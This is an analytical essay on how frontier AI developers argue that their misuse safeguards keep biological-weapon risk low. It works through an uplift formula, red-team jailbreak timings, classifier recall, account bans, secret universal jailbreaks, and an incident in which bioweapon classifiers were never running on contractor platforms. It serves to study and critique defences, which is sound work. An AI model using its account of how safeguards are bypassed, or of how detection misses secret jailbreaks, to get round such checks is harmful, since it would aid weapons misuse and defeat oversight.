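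AISI may now be less able to follow the trend. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI early access, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Later that month, ITPro reported that AISI would also not get early access to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US authorities test the models first. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published the report.

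## How does a safeguard test become an estimate of risk?

Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to jailbreak might stop one attacker but barely slow another. Whether they are good enough depends on how many attackers there are, how long they are willing to work, and how much the AI would help them once they got through. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the difficulty as deciding what to measure and what result would be good enough for a given level of risk.

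Clymer and colleagues, from Redwood Research, MATS, MIT and AISI, give one answer in their 2025 example safety case. Its imaginary developer measures how much the safeguards delay an attacker, then estimates how much that delay reduces the attacker's chance of success.

The attackers in the example have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer already knows that its AI assistant would help such people if it had no safeguards.

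### Measuring the lost time

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder ones, but must then show that its safeguards treat both kinds alike.

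A red team tries to get the assistant to answer the requests. Some members are contractors, who earn a wage and a bonus for success, and others take part in a public bug bounty. The contractors own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder would gain from a release and might not try hard enough. Testers can reword requests, split them up and start with the easiest. A real attacker has less freedom, because an attack needs particular answers in a particular order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards.

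The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening new accounts and find fewer jailbreaks. Instead of banning testers, it tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use.

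Patching creates another difference between the test and real use. The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the next patch, but the experts in the example think a novice would gain nothing from answers beyond the first three each day. The developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests during the test.

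### The formulas

The developer calculates the yearly risk as

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt |
| t | Time that an attacker invests in an attempt |
| f(t) | Probability density of t, which describes how many attackers give up early and how many persist |
| p(t) | Probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t |

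The integral, taken over all t from zero upwards, is the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. The developer needs three versions of p: p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with them. The result it wants is

uplift = risk with the safeguarded assistant − risk with no assistant

The subtraction matters because attackers already have search engines and textbooks.

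(The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the risk with no assistant contains p_pre. This must be a slip, because their definitions call for p_none. With p_pre in its place, a safeguarded assistant could never appear to add any risk.)

Experts estimate p_none, and they use capability tests to estimate p_pre. The developer then derives p_post from the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

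Let r be the number of requests an attacker has had answered, Q the number of requests the attacker makes per day without safeguards, and E(r) the total days spent evading safeguards to get r answers. The attacker reaches request r after r/Q days without safeguards, and makes the same progress after r/Q + E(r) days with them. For example, at three requests a day, an attacker has 90 answers by day 30 without safeguards. If evading safeguards takes 36 days, the attacker needs until day 66 to have the same chance of success.

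### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. There are ten attempts a year. Of the attackers, 70% give up after 60 days and 30% after 120 days, an average of 78 days. Their chance of success rises steadily, by 1 percentage point every 100 days if they have no AI and by 5 points if they have the unguarded assistant. Attackers make three requests a day. D is left out, so the results are expected successes per year.

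Without AI, the expected number is 10 × 78 × 0.01/100 = 0.078. With the unguarded assistant, it is five times as high, or 0.39.

If evading the safeguards adds 0.4 days to each request, a request takes 0.73 days instead of 0.33. Attackers then complete only about 45% as many requests before they give up, and expected successes fall to 0.177. If attackers can instead find one universal jailbreak in ten days and reuse it, they lose only those ten days, and expected successes are 0.34.

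| | Expected successes per year | Uplift | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.078 | | |
| Unguarded assistant | 0.39 | 0.312 | 0% |
| Evasion costs 0.4 days per request | 0.177 | 0.099 | 68% |
| One universal jailbreak costs 10 days | 0.34 | 0.262 | 16% |

A delay on every request removes much more uplift than a longer delay that attackers face only once. The search for a universal jailbreak would have to take about 43 days to remove as much uplift as a delay of 0.4 days per request. If attackers could find one in the six hours that AISI needed for GPT-5.5, counted as one working day, the safeguards in the example would remove less than 2% of the uplift.

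A short test can rank these two systems in the wrong order. After nine days, testers of the system with the ten-day universal jailbreak would have no answers, while testers of the other would have more than 20. The developer would probably conclude that the first system was safer, although it removes only 16% of the uplift. The developer has to extrapolate each curve beyond the test period, and a curve that is still at zero provides almost no basis for doing so. Clymer and colleagues favour continuous testing partly for this reason.

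The average time to evade the safeguards can also mislead. If half the attackers evade them with no delay and the other half need 0.8 days per request, the average is still 0.4 days, but the safeguards remove only 44% of the uplift, compared with 68% when every attacker needs 0.4 days. The fast attackers gain more uplift than the slow ones lose, so the developer needs to know how much evasion times vary among testers.

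The classifier's recall affects the estimate only through E(r), because a classifier that catches more requests makes each answer take longer to get. Suppose an attacker keeps rewriting blocked requests, misses are independent, and each try takes half an hour of an eight-hour day. At OpenAI's 80.6% recall for cybersecurity, an answer takes about five tries, or 0.32 days, and the safeguards in the example remove 61% of the uplift. At OpenAI's 94.8% recall for biology, an answer takes about 19 tries, or 1.2 days, and the safeguards remove 98%. The higher recall would make almost no difference against an attacker with a universal jailbreak.

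Much of the protection may also come from bans. For example, if attackers lose an account every ten requests and need three days to open another, replacing accounts would take 0.3 of the 0.4 days per request, and jailbreaking would take the other 0.1. Without bans, the safeguards would then remove 29% of the uplift instead of 68%. A developer that relies on the 68% figure needs good evidence about its identity checks as well as its classifiers.

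The formula is inaccurate when safeguards are very strong. If evading them takes more than about 1.3 days per request, the formula gives attackers a lower chance of success than they would have with no AI. In reality, they would stop using the assistant, so the developer should count the uplift as zero and not claim that the assistant makes the world safer.

### What happens if the safeguards fail after release

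After release, many more people look for jailbreaks, and some of them publish what they find. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below its threshold. It keeps the red team working during deployment, with permission to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker might. If it estimates that the risk will exceed the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

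The choice of one month is arbitrary, so Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check that it is short enough. Attempts start at random times. On a chosen date, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the unguarded pace. Many runs of the simulation show how the yearly risk changes from day to day. With Clymer and colleagues' example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, which leaves enough time for a one-month response.

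The risk rises gradually because attackers need time to benefit from the better help. The same happens in the worked example if each success comes at the end of an attempt and the new jailbreak takes no time to use. If the original safeguards take up 0.4 days of an attacker's time per request, the uplift rises from 0.099 successes a year to 0.181 after 30 days and 0.263 after 60. A developer with a threshold of 0.2 would have about 37 days to respond. With a threshold of 0.15, the developer would have only about 19 days, so the one-month rule would be too slow, even though the developer's estimate before release was well below the threshold.

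The month also begins only when the developer notices the jailbreak. If the developer has 37 days to spare and takes 30 to respond, it has to discover the jailbreak within a week. This is realistic if someone posts the jailbreak online, but much less so if a small group finds it and keeps it secret.

The simulation assumes that a jailbroken assistant is as useful as an unguarded one, which is pessimistic but appears reasonable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Nearly all of the jailbreaks barely reduced the most capable model's ability to answer biology questions. Losses were larger on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. The paper concludes that safety cases should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

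### Which claims rest on measurement?

Clymer and colleagues arrange the whole argument as a tree of claims. The table leaves out some of the lowest branches.

| Claim | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| C0: The assistant does not add more than the threshold level of risk | C1, C2 and C3 | Follows from the other claims |
| C1: It could add that much risk only by helping novices along one path to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests | Judgement about measurements |
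| C2: With the safeguards and policies in place, risk along that path stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 | Follows from the claims below it |
| C2.1: The developer corrects problems within a month | Its own policy | Commitment |
| C2.2.1: The main red-team test does not overstate the safeguards | Records of the testers' skills, pay and access; experts' view that the requests are representative | Records and judgement |
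| C2.2.2: The test does not overstate the cost of bans | Separate ban test, with expert adjustments | Measurement and judgement |
| C2.2.3: The uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert assessment | Judgement |
| C2.2.4: The simulation does not understate how fast risk could rise | Expert assessment | Judgement |
| C2.3: The estimated risk for the next month is below the threshold | Result of the uplift model | Calculation |
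| C3: The safeguards stay in place | Policy, and the view that no outsider is likely to remove them | Commitment and judgement |

The developer measures what the assistant can do and how long testers take to get answers and to replace a banned account. Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without AI. They also judge whether the measurements apply to real attackers.

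The number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out when a developer calculates the share of uplift that its safeguards remove, so the 68% in the worked example would be the same with one attempt a year or a hundred. They do affect the top-level claim, which compares the uplift itself with a fixed threshold. If each success killed 1,000 people, ten attempts a year would mean about 99 extra expected deaths, and one attempt a year would mean about ten. With a threshold of 50, the developer could release the model under the second estimate but not the first, even though the red-team results are identical.

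Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined how doubts about individual claims add up. They took a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, in which seven components all had to be true for the conclusion to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer had to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. The researchers doubt that anyone could be that confident in claims that depend on predictions.

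The same arithmetic gives a discouraging result for the example safety case, whose full tree has 11 lowest-level claims. If a reviewer were 95% confident in each claim and errors in the claims were independent, the chance that all 11 are true would be only 57%. To be 95% confident in all 11 together, the reviewer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each. However, a false claim does not necessarily mean that the risk exceeds the threshold. If the requests were slightly unrepresentative but the testers were far better than any novice, the risk estimate could still be high enough.

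Barrett and colleagues studied an inability argument and point out that the result depends on the argument's structure. The case would be less fragile if several different arguments supported the same claim, or if the top-level claim already allowed for some probability of harm. The example safety case does the latter, since its top-level claim sets a limit on expected harm. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state how confident they are in each claim, which would at least show reviewers which claims are most in doubt.

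### Is time the only thing that matters?

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. One of these assumptions is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.

The formula counts the time an attacker spends but not the money, and an attacker who buys a jailbreak may lose almost no time. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. The example safety case partly accounts for spending, because its red team has a cash budget and its developer buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford. The developer still has to convert dollars into days before using them in the formula.

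An assistant could also lead more people to attempt misuse. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that people may be more likely to try if they have a better chance of success. In estimating the risk from a future AI that coaches people through laboratory work and planning, Righetti therefore doubles the rate of attempts among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology. Clymer and colleagues instead assume a fixed number of attempts.

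If the safeguarded assistant in the worked example raises the number of attempts from 10 to 15 a year, the uplift is 15 × 0.0177 − 0.078 = 0.188, nearly twice the original estimate of 0.099. Using 15 for both cases understates the uplift, giving only 0.149, because it also raises the estimated risk without the assistant. The developer needs separate estimates of how many people would try with the assistant and without it.

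*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four factors, all of which AI can change: the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. The paper estimates that the AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models. If AI raised each factor by 50%, the risk would be about five times as high, but a developer that looked only at the chance of success would see a rise of 50%.

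This is a serious problem for the simple uplift model, though not for the general approach. A developer could give a, D and f(t) different values with and without the assistant and keep the rest of the calculation. But it would have to ask experts for more numbers, and experts disagree most about these quantities. In Murray and colleagues' study, nine specialists gave estimates for one attack scenario, discussed their differences and then revised their answers. Their estimates of AI's effect varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%.

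Harms that need only a few requests are harder to fit into the argument. If an attacker needed just five answers from the assistant, safeguards that added 0.4 days per request would delay the attacker by two days and remove about 3% of the uplift in the worked example. A quick attack would also leave the developer no time to respond, despite its one-month policy. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is difficult to make for such harms, and they leave threats that develop quickly as an open problem.

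### How good are the numbers that experts supply?

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution when the conclusion depends on its details. Choosing pessimistic values reduces the danger of underestimating risk, but it can also lead developers to restrict assistants that are safe enough, which they compare to crying wolf.

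Later models represent uncertainty more explicitly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the method behind Murray and colleagues' work. Experts give a range for each factor, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible risks instead of a single estimate. Murray and colleagues still recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions.

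Righetti's ranges show how wide such a distribution can be. The central estimate is that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI gained the coaching abilities and nobody added mitigations. The 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without those abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, so a developer with a 1% threshold could use the analysis to argue for either decision. The sevenfold rise in the central estimate is still evidence that the abilities matter, even though the absolute level of risk is very uncertain.

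Experiments could replace some of the guesses, particularly those about p_none and p_pre. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with and without help from an Amazon model. One group first planned without the model and then revised its plans with it, so the researchers could separate the benefit of writing a plan with AI from the benefit of improving an existing one. The experts who graded the plans did not know which group had written them.

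The model produced some expert-level instructions in every domain, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer that estimated p_pre from answer quality alone would therefore probably have set it too high in the other three domains. The study is also a limited source for the formula, because its success rates are graders' estimates of whether a plan would work and it does not show how the chance of success grows over months of effort.

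Laboratory trials measure success directly, but only for part of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in such a trial with only a doubling of the risk of an outbreak. In the worked example, a fivefold increase in p multiplies the risk by five. These figures are compatible because p covers the entire attempt, including steps that laboratory skill doesn't help with, and because the forecasters were considering outbreaks from all human causes. A developer that put a laboratory trial's result straight into the formula could overestimate the uplift considerably.

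Experts have also estimated the effect of mitigations directly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% if a package of mitigations was also in place. On these medians, the package removes about 89% of the increase. But the package combined protection against jailbreaks with closed model weights and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and customers, so a developer can't attribute the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

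## What argument do developers make about biological misuse?

Anthropic does not calculate the risk of biological misuse in this way. According to its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), nobody can yet base such an estimate on solid real-world statistics. The company had promised safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models. It interpreted this as a commitment to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain a weapon and to put significant obstacles in the way. Even if every step of the resulting argument is correct, it does not show how much risk remains.

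### Anthropic's argument in 2025

The attacker in Anthropic's argument is a person or small group with a basic scientific education and weeks or months to spend on the project.

| Step | Support in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Such people need dozens of answers from the model, spread over weeks or months | Advice from biosecurity experts; Anthropic keeps the details internal |
| 2. To get those answers, they need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact | Inference from step 1 |
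| 3. Classifiers make such jailbreaks hard to find | Red-team tests, mostly of earlier classifiers |
| 4. Anthropic will notice the jailbreaks that people do find | A plan: bug bounty, monitoring of traffic, searches of forums and black markets |
| 5. Anthropic can repair the classifiers within days | An experiment with retraining |
| 6. Other routes, such as stealing the model, are unlikely to succeed | Mostly judgement |
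| Conclusion: significant obstacles block the likeliest path to harm | Steps 1 to 6 |

The first step determines what the argument leaves out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the safeguards are not meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent, though they often do. Anthropic gives lower priority to jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, and its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. It designed its security to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers, so the argument does not cover theft by a government.

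Anthropic's most debatable choice is to exclude short conversations, in which someone might get a detailed plan from the model in one session and then carry it out alone. Anthropic was not confident about how likely this was, but thought that a person with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing advice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later Anthropic document, the blogger Zvi (2026) objects that a project may be stuck on only one or two bottlenecks, which a single exchange could remove. Anthropic lends this objection some support by describing the processes it worries about as often having one or more bottleneck steps.

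The 2025 wet-lab trial is mildly reassuring on this point. Very few participants completed the core tasks even with eight weeks of help from language models, so one good answer would probably not have been enough for most of them. But the participants were beginners using older models. Step 1 is least likely to hold for an attacker who already has most of the skills and lacks one piece of knowledge.

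### How hard were the jailbreaks to find?

The main evidence for step 3 came from a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After succeeding on seven questions, they still needed at least three hours for the last one, so the jailbreaks did not transfer effortlessly from one question to the next.

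Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers it released were smaller than its earlier ones and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, both of which could make them easier to defeat. It therefore ran automated tests on the release version as well. The release version blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions. It also stopped 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. These results show that the release version was no weaker against old attacks, but they don't measure how long a person would need to invent a new one.

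Step 2 gave Anthropic a second defence, because a jailbreak that degrades the model's answers is of little use to an attacker. In the public challenge, testers' successful answers contained about 69% as much of the expected detail as an unrestricted model's answers, averaged over the eight questions. This probably understates how much detail the jailbreaks could produce, since testers moved on as soon as an answer passed. On one question, their answers were more detailed than the unrestricted model's.

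Anthropic tested the same idea in a small trial with 24 participants who had scientific training but no biology experience. They had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had an unrestricted model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the safeguarded model did no better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both.

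The trial shows that getting past a classifier does not guarantee useful help. But it tested one jailbreak with eight people, who had technical problems at the start and got an extra day to compensate. Anthropic warns against assuming that all jailbreaks degrade a model's answers as much. Later testing found that most jailbreaks barely affect the biology answers of the most capable Claude model, which suggests that this degradation now offers much less protection against misuse.

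### One day in every five to ten

Steps 4 and 5 concern what happens once a jailbreak exists. To test its repairs, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the older attacks, trained a new classifier on those variations, and tested it on the newer attacks. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took an hour or two, though releasing the new classifier could take days.

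Anthropic concluded that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". This is the closest the 2025 argument comes to quantifying its top-level claim, and how reassuring it is depends on how attackers use the model. In a 90-day project, such a jailbreak would be available for 9 to 18 days, or fewer. An attacker who knew all the questions in advance could ask dozens of them on one of those days and would lose almost nothing from having no jailbreak on the others.

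Someone who needs help whenever an experiment fails is worse off. If each day's availability were independent, they would wait an average of four to nine days for a working jailbreak each time, so twenty problems would add 80 to 180 days of waiting. The estimate therefore supports the conclusion only if novices mostly need troubleshooting, which they can't request in advance. Real repairs would also make jailbreaks available for several days in a row and then unavailable for a long period, which suits an attacker who can save up questions.

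### What had changed by February 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) compared some of these expectations with experience. The company knew of no publicly known universal jailbreak since it launched the classifiers, a much better result than one day in ten. Its contractors had found none in private forums either, although Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the forums where people trade them.

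The evidence on repair was less favourable. Bug-bounty participants and outside testers had privately found universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It does not say how long this took, so readers can't tell whether "within days" is still a fair description. If one of these jailbreaks had become public, anyone could have used it until Anthropic fixed it.

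Anthropic had also reduced its reliance on offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed. It had called this an important backstop in 2025, but by February it had "de-emphasized" it because the results weren't actionable enough. The main remaining ways of learning about jailbreaks are the bug bounty, other red-teaming and searches of the internet, which all depend on somebody outside Anthropic reporting or advertising what they found. They are least likely to reveal a jailbreak that one attacker discovers and keeps secret. Anthropic does still look for misuse, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

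In its original argument, Anthropic said that to use a secret jailbreak, an attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and everyone who posts jailbreaks online, which it called unlikely. In February, it called the same scenario plausible, but said that extensive red-teaming finds only a limited number of universal jailbreaks. It added that many of these exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may block others that nobody has reported.

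Anthropic raised the maximum reward in its jailbreak bounty program from $26,000 to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month took part. The new maximum is more than the novices in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case could pay for a jailbreak. Someone who found a jailbreak could still sell it to several buyers, or sell it first and then claim the bounty.

Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers, so they don't need a jailbreak. By February, one life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Staff with US security clearances could also use a separate government version without classifiers. Anthropic vets organisations by hand and, since November 2025, has limited exemptions at large organisations to employees who need them. It expects to grant more exemptions, so the safety of this route will depend more on vetting and less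 on classifier performance.

Anthropic judged the overall risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible", though it remained very uncertain about how much its models would help a real attacker. The most recent planning trial it could cite tested Claude Opus 4. Participants using the model scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.5 was just under the 2.8 at which Anthropic would have considered the stronger protections necessary, and every participant still made critical mistakes. Anthropic had not repeated the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic now treats several models as able to give beginners significant help with known weapons. As models become more capable, the argument depends more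 on the safeguards.

### The classifiers that were not running

In August 2026 Anthropic revised the February judgement from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company had discovered that its biological classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of these vendors could not have kept out even the kind of attacker the classifiers are meant to stop.

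The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so no later review would have caught the problem. Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent in that period.

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
| Others | 62 |

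Staff read all 62 of the other conversations and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found a handful that were possibly dual-use but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. The review is good evidence that nobody ran a long weapons project through these platforms, provided that Sonnet 5 missed little. The short conversations are reassuring only if step 1 of the original argument also holds.

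In February Anthropic had written that it expected failures of its output classifiers to be rare, and that it would regard any such failure as similar to, but worse than, a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. By that standard, 50,000 people had access to something worse than a universal jailbreak for eleven months. That is about five times the number of exemptions the life-sciences company had. The public did not have this access, so the incident doesn't disprove the claim about publicly known jailbreaks, but it does show that the claim covered only one of the ways classifiers can fail.

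Anthropic concluded that it probably has other, similar gaps that it doesn't know about. In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors used a stolen access key to reach unassigned models, including Mythos Preview, which was exposed without biological blocking for about two weeks. Zvi writes that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance that the person had bypassed them entirely. Measurements of recall or jailbreaking time would not detect such a bypass.

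### OpenAI's argument from friction

OpenAI relies on the same picture of the novice but places less weight on universal jailbreaks. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A novice needs repeated troubleshooting, tailored to whatever has gone wrong in that person's own experiment.
2. Refusals and classifiers stop most of these requests. OpenAI trains them separately so that they make different mistakes.
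3. OpenAI bans accounts that keep making such requests.
4. The resulting friction is enough to keep the risk of severe harm sufficiently low.

OpenAI publishes measurements for the second premise, though they have the problems with test sets and correlated misses discussed earlier. Taken at face value, they indicate a serious obstacle. At the biology monitor's published recall, a novice who needed 50 dangerous answers would trigger about 910 blocks, counting only requests that the model itself would not refuse. If OpenAI closed an account after every 20 blocks, the novice would go through about 45 accounts.

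The third premise has much less public evidence behind it. OpenAI doesn't report how many blocked requests lead to a ban, or how long a banned user needs to return. It also can't ban users too readily, because legitimate biologists set off the same monitor. A virologist who asks for help with a difficult experiment every week could soon look like a persistent attacker unless a person or a better classifier reviews the account. Trusted access helps because once virologists have it, OpenAI can be stricter with everyone else.

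A universal jailbreak would undermine the second and third premises together. Requests would no longer be blocked, so there would be no friction and no record on which to base a ban. OpenAI's argument therefore needs something like Anthropic's steps 3 to 5, at least for skilled attackers.

OpenAI supports its release decisions with an internal Safeguards Report and publishes only a summary. Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could learn from a full account of the threat which steps are hardest and which safeguards are weakest. Anthropic also withholds its threat models for this reason. But readers of the summary have to trust the judgement that the friction is "enough", and that judgement is what connects the test results with risk.

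### Google DeepMind's outline

Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the general form of Google DeepMind's mitigation argument. If a red team at least as well resourced as real attackers can't defeat the safeguards, the developer infers that real attackers would fail too.

An advantage of this argument is that it doesn't depend on novices needing months of help, because if the red team can't get even one dangerous answer, it doesn't matter how many an attacker needs. That is a very high standard in practice. The paper describes how to build a safety case but doesn't make one for a particular Gemini model.

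A safety case for Gemini 3.1 Pro could not rest on the claim that a competent red team would fail to jailbreak the model, because FAR.AI easily found universal jailbreaks using only public techniques. Google could still argue that the model is too weak to help a novice make a biological weapon, in which case the jailbreaks would matter little for biological misuse.

### Hours of jailbreaking, months of work

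Critics of Anthropic's policy object to all arguments of this kind on the grounds that someone prepared to spend months making a weapon will hardly be deterred by a few dozen hours of jailbreaking. The four people who won Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average, a little over six working days. In the uplift model's worked example, a one-time delay of that length removes only about 10% of the uplift.

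The 50-hour average covers only the people who succeeded, and they were presumably better at jailbreaking than most would-be poisoners or terrorists. Another 335 people got past the first question but never finished. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and can get help from a friend or buy it.

The attacker has to keep finding new jailbreaks because the developer repairs the old ones. If each search takes S days and each jailbreak then works for L days, the attacker has access for L/(L + S) of the time. The table shows this fraction for two search times, assuming eight-hour days and that every repair forces the attacker to start again.

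| Search time per jailbreak | Works for 3 days | Works for 10 days | Works for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 32% | 62% | 91% |
| 570 hours | 4% | 12% | 46% |

The longer search time accounts for the reply that classifiers have improved. Anthropic's tests of its current classifiers suggest that the average search would take at least this long, which is 14 weeks of full-time work and comparable in length to the weapons project itself. If the figure holds for biology and for real attackers, the objection is much weaker.

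There is good reason to doubt that the argument holds for the best attackers. According to Zvi, the August report shows that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. The Institute has better access than an outsider would, and it is also unusually skilled. If a government team regularly finds what more than 100 bounty hunters a month have missed, a skilled private group might do so too, and Anthropic can't count on the bounty hunters to find the same jailbreak first.

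The table also shows that faster classifier improvement can't fully make up for slow detection. A jailbreak that takes 570 hours to find but works for 60 days gives the attacker more access than one that takes 50 hours to find and works for three days. Since 2025, jailbreaks of Anthropic's models have apparently become harder to find, but repairs have taken longer than planned and the company has scaled back one method of detecting secret jailbreaks.

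Two experiments would do most to settle the dispute. In the first, testers with only an ordinary user's access would try to get useful answers to the full range of biological questions from the released system, and the developer would publish how long each tester spent, including those who failed. In the second, a red team would find a jailbreak, keep it secret from the people who run the safeguards, and use it at the pace of a real project until somebody noticed. Bug bounties can't supply the second result, because participants report their jailbreaks to get paid. Even the 50-hour figure would be a substantial obstacle if most secret jailbreaks lasted only a few days, but the critics would be right if they lasted for months.

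### Links that are missing from the published arguments

Anthropic's argument resembles Clymer and colleagues' example safety case. Both focus on novices and one path to harm, rely on paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, and give the developer about a month to correct a problem. Anthropic promises to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days if it learns of a change that weakens the argument. But Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether a month is quick enough. Anthropic gives no comparable reason for its 30 days, and it would be hard to give one without estimating how quickly attackers would benefit from a failure.

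Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the curve relating jailbreaking time to an attacker's chance of success. Anthropic has parts of it from planning trials that compare people with and without an unrestricted model. The trial with 24 participants also includes a jailbroken model. But these trials lasted two or three days and produced written plans, so they don't show how much a delay of several weeks would reduce the chance of producing a weapon. Neither company states how much account bans hinder attackers, although this is central to OpenAI's argument.

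The number of attackers is also missing, at least for known weapons. For novel weapons, Anthropic's August report, as relayed by Zvi, estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon. The resulting estimates range from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these factors give for ten such groups. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance of accidental release.

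A range whose top is 400 times its bottom can't show whether a risk is acceptable, but critics can dispute its particular inputs, which they can't do with the words "very low". Anthropic also makes a different kind of argument about novel weapons. The Next Web reports that the company says its models may already give relevant attackers significant uplift, and that it relies on the claim that the models can't functionally substitute for scarce human experts.

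The contractor incident showed another weakness. The example safety case relies partly on the view that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards, but at Anthropic safeguards were missing without any outsider removing them. The company regularly tested whether its classifiers blocked the same content on its own service and on two cloud platforms, but it had not considered that misuse could happen on the contractor platforms. A complete case would need to list every route to the model, with evidence that the classifiers are running on each. Outside scrutiny might have helped, but METR (2026), which reviewed part of the February report, covered the risks from automated research and not the argument about biological weapons.

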